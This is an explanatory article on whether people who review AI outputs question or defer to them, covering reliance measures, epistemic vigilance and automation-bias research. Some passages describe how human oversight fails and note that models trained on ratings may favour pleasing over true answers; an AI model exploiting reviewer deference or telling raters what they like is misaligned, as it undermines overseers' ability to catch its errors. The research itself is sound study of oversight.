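# Whether Human Reviewers Question AI Advice or Defer to It

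## What reviewers of AI do and how their reliance is measured

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people called reviewers judge what an AI system produces or does, and can accept, correct or reject it. Some do this for a living, grading a model's outputs for the company that trains it. Many more people act as reviewers when they read an AI's answer before relying on it or click "approve" on an action it proposes. Reviewers often also see an AI's opinion of the output, in the form of a suggested verdict, an explanation or a critique.

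The arrangement protects people only if the reviewer's judgment adds something to the AI's. A reviewer who defers adopts the AI's answer without judging it on other grounds, so a wrong answer gets through as if nobody had reviewed it. Two bodies of research suggest different expectations about how often reviewers defer. Cognitive scientists have proposed that people have epistemic vigilance, a set of mental mechanisms for assessing a source and a message before believing it. Researchers who study automated aids report automation bias, in which people rely on an aid's cues, or on the absence of cues, instead of seeking other evidence. Testing either expectation on AI requires knowing what reviewers do in their work and what counts as deferring too much.

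### Four review tasks

Developers train language models partly on human ratings. People say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more like those, so an error that raters make consistently ends up in the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, devotes part of its research agenda to this problem. Its *Cognitive Science* gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, add that common biases in human judgment, such as anchoring on a number or settling for the first acceptable option, also affect the ratings.

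Checking factual claims is a narrower job, in which the reviewer decides whether a sentence is true. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters labelled single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. They could search the web. Some also saw output from an AI fact-checker, which split the sentence into claims, looked up evidence, quoted it, reasoned about each claim and proposed a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output, from search results alone to the full reasoning with a verdict and a confidence score.

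When a question is too hard for a reviewer to check directly, researchers have tried asking the reviewer to judge arguments about it instead. In a debate, one copy of a model defends an answer, another copy attacks the argument, and a human judge decides which copy is right. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the general name for methods meant to let people judge AI outputs they could not reliably assess alone. The idea is to turn a hard problem into an easier one that people can judge reliably. However, the judge has no neutral helper, because all the advice comes from systems arguing for a side.

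AI agents carry out work in many steps by running commands, editing files and using other software, and they have given reviewers the task of approving actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a typical approval step in a platform for scientific computing. Before the agent submits a job or writes a file outside the user's own project folders, it shows the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. It needs no approval to read logs or look things up in the documentation. In software development, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents ask for approval to change files, run commands, and access or share data. Reviewing the finished code can't replace reviewing these requests because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, an action's effects may never appear in the code. For example, a developer who reads every line at the end will not find a file that the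 agent deleted along the way. A request for approval is also a form of advice, since an agent that asks to run a command is in effect recommending it.

### Why agreement proves little

AISI asks whether raters given assistance "ignore the assistance (overconfidence) or follow it slavishly (overreliance), relative to optimal", where the optimum depends on how accurate the model is. The same question applies to the other tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the concern of overreliance, in which a rater who gets the answer along with a persuasive explanation might always defer, cancelling the benefit of having a person there.

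The hard part of judging reliance "relative to optimal" is deciding what counts as optimal. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of every 100 items and a reviewer working alone is right on 70. If the reviewer cannot tell which ten items the AI got wrong, the best policy is to accept everything and score 90. To an observer, this looks like complete deference, and it includes ten accepted errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers two ways to assess such a reviewer. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the AI was right on each item, so the reviewer failed ten times. Strategy-graded reliance depends on whether one could expect the AI to do better than the reviewer, so the reviewer did nothing wrong.

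In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people scored higher on a measure of reliance without getting better at telling sound advice from flawed. Participants received advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials, in four versions that differed in how much detail came with the advice. The share of trials on which people followed good advice or overrode bad advice rose from 61.8% with the bare recommendation to 66.9% with the fullest version. The share rose because people followed the AI more often and the AI was usually right; someone who accepted every recommendation unread would have scored 75%.

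Agreement is also a flawed measure of reliance because a person and an AI often agree when both are right. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the one the person would have made alone. They compare this with the level of reliance that would give a rational decision-maker with the same information the highest expected payoff. A person above that level over-relies on the AI, and a person below it under-relies. This is about as close as anyone has come to stating AISI's question formally.

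Guo and colleagues also split the shortfall from the best attainable score into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A reviewer who discriminates badly can produce both of the seemingly contradictory patterns found in earlier experiments. Teams of a person and an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggested that people should have followed it more, but most of the teams' errors came from accepting its wrong advice, which suggested that they should have followed it less.

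### Wrong advice and an unaided baseline

A test of deference needs some items on which the AI is wrong, some on which it is right, and a record of how reviewers perform without it. If the AI were always wrong, a reviewer who rejected everything would score best. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice as part of appropriate reliance. Published measures often don't distinguish the two. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found eight that reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight that reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether people were right to agree or switch.

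Twenty of those 22 experiments had people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again, so each person's first answer serves as a baseline. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. Someone whose first answer is right can keep it or switch to wrong advice, and someone whose first answer is wrong can keep it or switch to right advice. When the first answer and the advice match, the result doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice.

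The drawback is that few reviewers on the job write down an answer before looking at the AI's, and there is evidence, which Jain and colleagues cite, that making people commit first can itself reduce over-reliance. Their own study used a separate group who judged the same items without help. That group supplies the unaided baseline, and with it two definitions that work for any of the four tasks:

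- **Over-reliance** is doing worse than the unaided baseline on items where the AI is wrong.
- **Under-reliance** is remaining wrong on items where the AI gave the right answer.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are both rates. The fact-checking study measured raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences about which the AI fact-checker was least confident. Where the AI's verdict was wrong, unaided raters were right 61.5% of the time, and raters who saw only the AI's search results and quoted evidence were right 64.0% of the time. The raters with evidence did no worse than the unaided baseline, so they did not over-rely on the AI. Where the AI's verdict was right, unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time and raters with the evidence 79.3%. The remaining 20.7% is under-reliance, but it would be unfair to attribute it to stubbornness, since unaided raters got 28.7% of the same judgments wrong.

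Jain and colleagues acknowledge a limitation in how they sorted the sentences. They used the AI's final verdict, which these raters never saw, and the evidence on the screen may have been good even where the verdict was wrong. Saying that an AI was wrong is therefore ambiguous when its output has several parts.

### How far people move

A yes-or-no verdict can only hold or flip. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves, and psychologists have long done so for advice between people. The usual measure is

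weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a reviewer first estimates 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 120, they have moved 20 of the 60 units towards the advice, so their weight of advice is 0.33. The weight is 0 if the reviewer ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pools 129 datasets and puts the typical average at about 0.3.

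Whether a weight of 0.33 on advice is too low depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the reviewer. Bailey and colleagues treat 0.5 as the rational weight because the average of two independent estimates usually beats either one. That is right when the two estimates are equally good. More generally, if both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is the variance of the reviewer's errors divided by the sum of the two error variances. A weight of 0.33 is therefore correct when the adviser's error variance is twice the reviewer's. If the adviser's typical error is half the reviewer's, the correct weight is 0.8, and a reviewer who uses 0.33 gives the advice less than half the weight it should have.

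An average can also mislead about what people are doing. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) note in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that someone who ignores the advice seven times in ten and adopts it completely the other three times also averages 0.3, without ever compromising. A mean of 0.3 would hide those three complete adoptions, which are the cases that matter in oversight.

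### Sensitivity and criterion

Most reviewing comes down to whether to object. Let H be the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer flags and F the share of sound outputs that the same reviewer flags by mistake. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, turns these two shares into two separate quantities, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones. The criterion, c, measures how much suspicion it takes before the reviewer objects:

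d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and shares below 50% become negative. A higher c means the reviewer is less inclined to object.

A reviewer might flag 60% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. After an AI starts endorsing the outputs, the same reviewer might flag 40% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones.

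| | Without endorsement | With endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| H (faulty outputs flagged) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| F (sound outputs flagged) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| z(H) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −1.75 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| c | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones almost as well as before (d′ is only slightly lower) but objects much less often. A shift like this lets more faults through while reducing needless objections to sound outputs. Reducing both kinds of error requires a higher d′.

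Plain accuracy can be misleading here because it can rise while a reviewer catches fewer faults. If 100 of every 1,000 outputs are faulty, the reviewer in the table catches 60 faults before the endorsements and 40 after, but the number of sound outputs wrongly flagged falls from 90 to 36. Accuracy therefore rises from 87.0% to 90.4%, even though the reviewer misses twenty more faults. The effect is stronger still for the human auditors that AISI describes, because nearly all the cases they see may be sound.

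A higher criterion is sometimes right, because an endorsement from an accurate AI makes a fault less likely, and a sensible reviewer should then want more evidence before objecting. In the standard version of the theory, the best criterion, c, is ln(β)/d′, where β is the ratio of sound to faulty outputs multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a missed fault. If one output in ten is faulty, the two errors are equally harmful and d′ is 1.5, the best c is 1.46, so the reviewer with a c of 1.00 is, if anything, too quick to object. If a missed fault is instead twenty times as harmful as a false alarm, the best c drops to −0.53, and the same reviewer is far too slow to object.

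Recommendations do shift people's criteria in experiments. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some alone and others with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. But the criterion (c) was lower by 0.19 to 0.34 in the three groups that saw a recommendation, which meant they were more ready to say the theme was present. People who received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation stayed close to those who worked alone. The result is good evidence that advice can shift the criterion without a significant change in accuracy, but it doesn't establish which way advice would shift it for someone whose job is to flag faults.

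Measuring how well reviewers tell faulty outputs from sound ones requires a test that includes sound outputs, some of them surprising enough to tempt a suspicious reviewer to reject them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of people who check AI-assisted work rewards suspicion if it counts only the errors they catch. Small tests also make d′ hard to calculate. A reviewer who catches five faults out of five has a hit rate (H) of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number of hits and one to the number of faults, which gives 5.5/6, or 0.92, and the same adjustment applies to false alarms. The estimate is still rough with so few faults, so a useful estimate of d′ for any one reviewer requires several sets of items.

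## The case for vigilance: people weigh a message by its source

The expectation that reviewers will question an AI's advice comes from the theory of epistemic vigilance, which is about how people treat what other people tell them. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued for the theory using existing work in philosophy, linguistics and psychology, and they call several of their assumptions speculative. But the theory fairly clearly predicts that how far people accept advice will depend on who gives it and how well it fits what they already believe.

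### Why listeners need a filter

We depend on other people for much of what we know. This usually serves us well, because they are wrong no more often than we are and know things we don't. Sperber and colleagues concede that if honest error were the only danger, it might make sense to trust everyone's competence blindly. Blind trust is dangerous because speakers have their own interests. A listener hopes to learn something true and relevant, while a speaker hopes to affect the listener, and a falsehood sometimes achieves that better than the truth. Sperber (2001) had already concluded, in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, that many of the beliefs people pick up from others are likely to be false even when communication is working as it should.

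If listeners lost more from lies than they gained from truths, natural selection would tend to remove the habit of listening, and speaking would then be pointless too. Since people talk and listen constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners can adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average, and that vigilance must have evolved together with the ability to communicate. But listeners who rejected only the most harmful lies could still gain more than they lost, so the argument gives no reason to expect that people catch most falsehoods.

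People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People walk without fear of collision because they keep track of one another's paths, mostly without noticing, and they pay closer attention when somebody looks careless or aggressive. A vigilant reviewer could likewise accept many outputs without much thought, as long as they look harder when there is reason to.

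### Checking the source and checking the content

Some of the proposed checks concern the speaker. A reliable informant has to be competent, which means having the information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. Both can vary with the topic and the situation. An expert on Japanese prints, for example, may give good advice about them except when selling one. Tracking these differences takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second. The ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People evidently look for signs of trustworthiness almost at once, but the experiment doesn't show that they judge it accurately.

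Other checks concern the message. Understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind, so noticing a contradiction takes little extra effort. The listener's response then depends on how much they trust the source and how sure they are of their own beliefs. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant round the corner, the listener dismisses the report. If a man who looks to be in his early twenties says he is 29, the listener corrects the guess, because the man ought to know. It is harder when a trusted friend says that a man the listener took for a doctor is only 22. Either the friend is wrong or the man isn't a doctor, and people typically have to think about which belief to give up.

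A speaker who expects disbelief can offer an argument. The listener can then check whether it would be incoherent to accept the premises and reject the conclusion, so a good argument can persuade someone who doesn't trust the speaker. Checking content works less well when the listener knows little about the subject and so has little to compare the message with. That listener has to judge the source instead.

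### Open vigilance

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, now calls the same mechanisms "open vigilance". In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he described the new name as a rebranding. It stresses what he sees as the main function of the checks, which is to let people accept more of what others tell them. Chimpanzees, he said, generally ignore a human who points to help them find something. Humans take in far more information from one another than other great apes do, and on his account they can do so safely because they check it.

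Mercier (2021) writes in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* that people reject a message that clashes with their prior beliefs unless its source has earned their trust or provides good arguments. He told 80,000 Hours that arguments can produce the most dramatic changes of mind. In laboratory studies, most people given a logic or mathematics problem with a tempting wrong answer choose that answer and feel sure of it. Yet they change their minds quite easily when somebody explains the right one.

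Mercier also thinks people err mainly by rejecting information they should have accepted, and less often by accepting bad information. He points out that people who distrust vaccines or believe that an election was fraudulent have all heard the correct account somewhere and rejected it.

But in each of those examples, someone accepted a false account and rejected a true one, so we can't tell from them which mistake people make more often. The examples also come from public controversies, where competing accounts are easy to find. A reviewer who is shown a single AI answer may never see the correct one, and can accept a false answer without rejecting anything.

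### What children do with an unreliable informant

Children show some vigilance from an early age. According to Sperber and colleagues, 16-month-olds notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and two-year-olds often try to correct statements they believe to be false. Experiments in which children have to choose whom to believe provide stronger evidence. Clément, Koenig and Harris told children aged three to five that one puppet always gave the right answer and another gave strange answers, and the children watched both puppets do so. The four- and five-year-olds then tended to believe the reliable puppet over the other. When a puppet contradicted what they had seen, they tended to trust their own observation.

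Mascaro and Sperber ran similar experiments on honesty. Three-year-olds preferred the word of a "kind" puppet to that of a "mean" one. But when the experimenters said that a puppet always lied, they tended to believe it anyway. Children aged four and over worked out that the opposite of what it said was true.

In *The evolution of testimony* (2013), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian objects that these experiments test very little of what the theory needs. The children already knew which puppet was bad, because an adult had told them or because they had watched it fail. The experiments show that children use information about a source once they have it, but not that they can discover a bad source when nobody has warned them. A reviewer looking at an AI's output often has no such warning.

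### How far adults move towards advice

Experiments on advice between adults have measured the effect of a source's reputation. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, ran three studies of how much weight people give to advice and a fourth of how much they will pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion, which is called egocentric discounting. They also formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, call discounting the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice they have received.

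The best summary of this research is the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, which covers 53 articles and 17,296 participants. Its 129 datasets yielded 346 estimates of the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their initial answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. The pooled average was 39%, somewhat above the 30% researchers expected from earlier work. Bailey and colleagues found no effect of age, gender or how individualist the country was, but the way experimenters described the adviser did affect how far people moved.

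| Description of the adviser suggests | Average movement towards the advice | After adjusting for possible missing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 32% | 29% |
| Neutral quality | 37% | 36% |
| High quality | 48% | 41% |

The averages follow the order that vigilance predicts, but the differences are modest. People treated a poor adviser almost the same as one they knew nothing about. Bailey and colleagues treat those two averages as equal in their discussion, although the difference was just significant in their main statistical model (p = 0.037). The adjustment in the last column narrows the gap between the worst and best advisers from 16 percentage points to 12, but it is tentative because a separate test found no significant sign of missing studies in any of the three groups.

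People may discount good advice heavily even while giving it more weight than other advice. The 48% weight is close to the 50% that Bailey and colleagues regard as rational, but some of the high-quality advisers were experts, and in other studies the advice was an average of many earlier participants' estimates. If nine people are each as accurate as the person receiving the advice, and their errors are independent and unbiased, their average deserves a weight of 90%. Conversely, 32% is too much weight for an adviser who is far less accurate than the recipient.

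Bailey and colleagues also found that advisers' actual accuracy predicted advice-taking when tested by itself. They left it out of the model that tested several predictors together, because they could code it for only 35% of the estimates. Their conclusion that perceived accuracy, but not actual accuracy, uniquely predicted advice-taking is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that people are insensitive to accuracy.

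In most of these experiments, people learned how good the adviser was from a description, so Michaelian's complaint about the puppets applies here too. The experiments show people responding to a label, which may be wrong. But they resemble the review of AI outputs more closely than a conversation would in one respect, because people received the advice through a computer in 111 of the 129 datasets, and most of the studies kept adviser and recipient anonymous to each other.

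The kind of question also mattered. When people had no informative details about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with an objectively correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings of a service or forecasts of a share price. If that carries over to AI, reviewers rating an essay's quality should be easier to sway than those checking a date.

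### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. This fits the finding that people take more advice when they know little about the subject or find the task hard, because they have fewer reasons of their own. It also suggests that people would give more weight to advice that comes with reasoning, as AI advice often does.

Yaniv and Kleinberger's work on reputation suggests that people dislike risk. If people weigh the harm from bad advice more heavily than the benefit from good advice, they will treat an average adviser much like a bad one. The small gap between poor and neutral advisers in the meta-analysis is consistent with this account.

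Some psychologists have suggested that people discount advice to keep their independence and a good opinion of themselves. If so, people in individualist countries might discount advice more, but Bailey and colleagues did not find this. Their result is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because a country's average individualism score is a poor guide to the motives of the people in a given experiment.

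The explanation closest to Sperber's theory is that people discount advice as a general precaution. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* argues that people's own perception and memory work for their benefit, whereas other people may try to mislead them, so some preference for one's own beliefs makes evolutionary sense. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, adds that participants in advice experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but that they live in a world where trusting too much can be very harmful.

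These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different responses to AI advice. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, they should resist an AI less when it explains itself. If they discount it because the adviser may want to mislead them, their resistance should depend on whether they think the AI, or the company behind it, has something to gain.

### The objection that people are bad at catching lies

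Michaelian accepts that people look out for deception to some extent, but his main objection is that this is different from detecting it. In the typical lie-detection experiment, people watch videotaped statements by strangers and judge which are lies. On average they are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a judge with no bias toward answering "lie" or "truth", that amounts to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2, which is very low.

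People have trouble spotting lies partly because they look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of respondents said that liars look away. Michaelian cites a review of 46 studies, of which 35 found no relationship between lying and looking away. Five found that liars look away more, and six found that truth-tellers do.

People also lean towards believing what they hear, a tendency researchers call truth bias, so their accuracy depends on what share of the statements are true. Someone who believed everything would be right half the time if half the statements were lies, and 90% of the time if only a tenth were.

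The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the 54% figure by supposing that a few liars are transparent and the rest are undetectable. He compares it to a true-or-false exam of 100 questions. If ten are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other 90 are so hard that everyone guesses, the average score will be 55 however able the students are. Levine later developed truth-default theory, which holds that people presume others are honest and become suspicious only when something prompts them. Michaelian similarly thinks that people accept what they hear by default, but that obviously odd behaviour occasionally prompts them to check it deliberately, and that these checks are reliable.

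Michaelian argues that speakers are mostly honest, even though they could easily get away with lying, because lying has drawbacks for the liar. Liars risk their reputation and may feel guilty. They also have to invent a consistent story, hold back the truth, and monitor both their own behaviour and the listener's. Michaelian gives this mental effort the most weight. He cites surveys in which most people report lying rarely and a few report lying a great deal, though he admits that this evidence is limited.

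Work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert goes further, suggesting that people believe a statement in the course of understanding it and reject it only afterwards. In one of his experiments, participants learned the meanings of Hopi words by reading sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed shortly by a signal that it was true or false. On some trials the experimenters distracted them as they took in the signal. Gilbert predicted that distracted participants would later remember false statements as true, and they did. If people began by suspending judgment, the distraction should have left them unsure.

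### Replies to the objection

Sperber and colleagues reply to Gilbert that his participants had no reason to spend effort on whether a Monishna is a star, because nothing follows from learning that it is not. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. This is a good reply for ordinary conversation, but it is less reassuring about review work, because a rater who labels one unfamiliar sentence after another may have about as little interest in each as Gilbert's participants had in Hopi words.

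Sperber and colleagues had already accepted in 2010 that people are bad at spotting liars from their manner. They argued that research should instead examine how people adjust their trust to the topic, the speaker and the situation. Michaelian confines his argument to dishonesty and leaves open how well people judge competence. Much of what reviewers need to catch in AI outputs is plain error, and being bad at spotting liars doesn't show that people will miss it.

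In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) replies to Michaelian that listeners' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. On this view, a low rate of lying is not evidence against vigilance, because vigilance deters lying.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as vigilance. A liar's reputation suffers only if someone finds out, and Michaelian agrees that people often find out later, from physical evidence or a third party. He calls this ordinary sensitivity to evidence and reserves the word "vigilance" for catching a lie as someone tells it. If checking afterwards also counts, the two positions are much closer than they look. Even the effort of lying depends partly on the audience, because a liar would have less need to avoid contradictions or watch the listener's face if listeners paid no attention.

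### What the theory predicts about reviewers

If people treat an AI as they treat a human adviser, reviewers are likely to follow it less when they believe it is poor, lose more trust in it after a visible failure than they gain after a success, and object most readily when an output contradicts something they know. If Mercier is right that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, reviewers' most common error is likely to be relying on the AI too little. Michaelian's account instead implies that reviewers will accept outputs by default until something strange makes them look again.

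This vigilance depends on cues about the source, and an AI may not supply the cues that a person would. One such cue is the speaker's interests. According to *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025), researchers don't understand well how listeners take a speaker's motives into account, even between people. But a buyer at least knows that the seller wants a sale. An AI earns no commission, so it may seem disinterested. Yet the company that built it has interests, and training on human ratings can favour answers that raters like over answers that are true. A reviewer can't detect that influence from the answer alone.

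Reputation is also harder to judge. A person can get to know a colleague over years, but developers replace their models often, so a reviewer's experience of one model may be a poor guide to the next. Many reviewers also never learn whether the outputs they accepted were right. They then have to rely on what others say about the AI, and Sperber and colleagues warn that people often accept a reputation simply because it is widespread. Sperber and colleagues are more hopeful about how people use Google. They note that people don't know how it ranks pages but use it because it has worked before, and that they may still judge for themselves the pages it finds.

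People also often pause or hedge when they are unsure, and Levine's transparent liars give themselves away. An AI's written answer can be equally fluent whether it is true or false, and any doubt it expresses may not match how likely it is to be wrong. If reviewers become suspicious only when they notice odd behaviour, a fluent, well-organised falsehood will not prompt them to check.

Michaelian argues that people are kept honest by the effort of lying and the risk of losing friends. These deterrents may also be missing for an AI. As far as a reader can tell, writing a false sentence takes an AI no more effort than writing a true one, and it has no friends to lose. Trusting by default could therefore be sensible with people but not with AI. If Sperber is right that honesty depends on vigilant listeners, then the honesty of an AI trained on human ratings depends partly on how carefully its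 raters check its answers.

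## The case for deference: people follow automated aids that are wrong

The experiments on vigilance mostly concern advice from other people. The evidence that reviewers will defer comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, starting with studies of pilots. Airliners gained computers that planned routes, monitored the engines and recommended what to do when something failed. Pilots kept their ordinary instruments, so they could check a computer's message against the gauges before acting on it, and researchers studied whether they did.

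### Pilots and a false fire warning

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment by Mosier, Palmer and Degani. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

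In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) used that term for two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

In one study, airline pilots flew simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed. In one event, the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning while the other engine readings stayed normal. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. Afterwards, many of them remembered further signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Reviewers who say they checked an AI's output may likewise sincerely believe they did, even when they did not.

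According to Jovchevski and colleagues, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. But no group in the experiment flew the same scenarios without the automation, so it couldn't show how many problems pilots would have missed anyway.

### The same task with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in a laboratory study published in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students worked at a simple flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could miss events or give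 wrong directives, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
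| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong directives. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. The students clearly over-relied on the aid, because they did far worse than unaided students when it failed.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap should raise alarm about cockpit design. The students with the aid still did better overall, because it helped them with the 88 events it handled correctly.

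The students also did only slightly better overall than the aid would have done alone. Someone who followed every recommendation would have got 88 events right, and the students averaged 88.7. On average, they responded correctly to 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures but got five of the other 88 events wrong.

The students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events on average, when it actually announced 94%. People can evidently underrate an aid and still rely on it too much. Students who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), as the theory of vigilance would predict. But they gave these estimates after the trials, and anyone who had caught the aid's mistakes would naturally report more of them. Commission errors correlated most strongly with the feeling that the aid had let the student offload responsibility for the task (0.66).

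A second experiment tested 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs, with both partners responsible for monitoring. On average, they followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Having a partner made no significant difference.

### How a reliable aid draws attention away

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) proposed that automation bias and complacency both arise from how people divide their limited attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its failure rate warrants. Its usual sign is that people detect fewer malfunctions than they would when doing the job by hand.

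The process starts when a person with other work to do uses an aid that is usually right. Because the aid seems to be monitoring the raw data, such as the gauges a pilot could use to check a warning, the person looks at the data less often and attends to the other work instead.

The aid is right on most trials, and each one makes checking the evidence seem less necessary. When the aid is wrong, the person may never find out, so experience rarely corrects the habit of relying on it. Eventually the aid fails when it matters, and by then the person has stopped checking the evidence that would reveal the failure. If the aid gives no warning of a real problem, the person misses the problem (an omission error), and if it gives a false warning, the person acts on it (a commission error).

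Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and their account explains why. Expertise helps people interpret a gauge only if they look at it. Experts also see a reliable aid succeed repeatedly, and they may get no more feedback about its hidden failures than novices do. Practice doesn't remove the effect because people who practice with a reliable aid usually get the right answer without checking.

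A visible failure can interrupt this process. In experiments on how the habit develops, an aid's failures affected people more than its successes did, much as human advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

Skitka's results only partly fit the attentional account. The students' errors suggest that they looked less at the gauges. But if the aid had freed their attention for other work, they should have done better at the joystick task, and their tracking did not improve significantly. They also did not find the session easier or report putting in less effort.

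### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow an aid without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available. In the strong form, they follow the aid even though they have seen the contrary evidence. Getting reviewers to look at the evidence would therefore help only with the weak form.

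Skitka tested which form explained the commission errors by showing people both sources at once. Seventy students imagined they were flying an airliner and heard a loud bang. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students made 18 choices, and each time the experimenters told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. Similar studies set in a car and a nuclear power plant also found no overall preference for the computer.

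These results suggest that the students at the simulator followed wrong directives because they didn't check the gauges. The evidence is indirect, though. The students in the imagined scenarios had no other work to do, and comparing two stated percentages is much easier than judging a source whose reliability nobody has measured.

In the car and nuclear scenarios, students also leaned towards the source that recommended stopping the car or shutting down the reactor over the one that implied all was well. At the simulator, the aid's wrong directives told people to act when the gauges generally indicated that they should do nothing or something different. Some commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting, whatever the source of the advice. People can also look at a contradictory reading without taking it in.

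Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) as evidence of the strong form. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without help from an AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI figure that contradicted their own independent assessment. The change improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

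Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful changes as automation bias. The experts had already formed their own judgments, so a failure to assess the cases themselves cannot fully explain these changes. The 38 changes are 7% of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so this figure doesn't measure how often the experts followed the AI when it was wrong.

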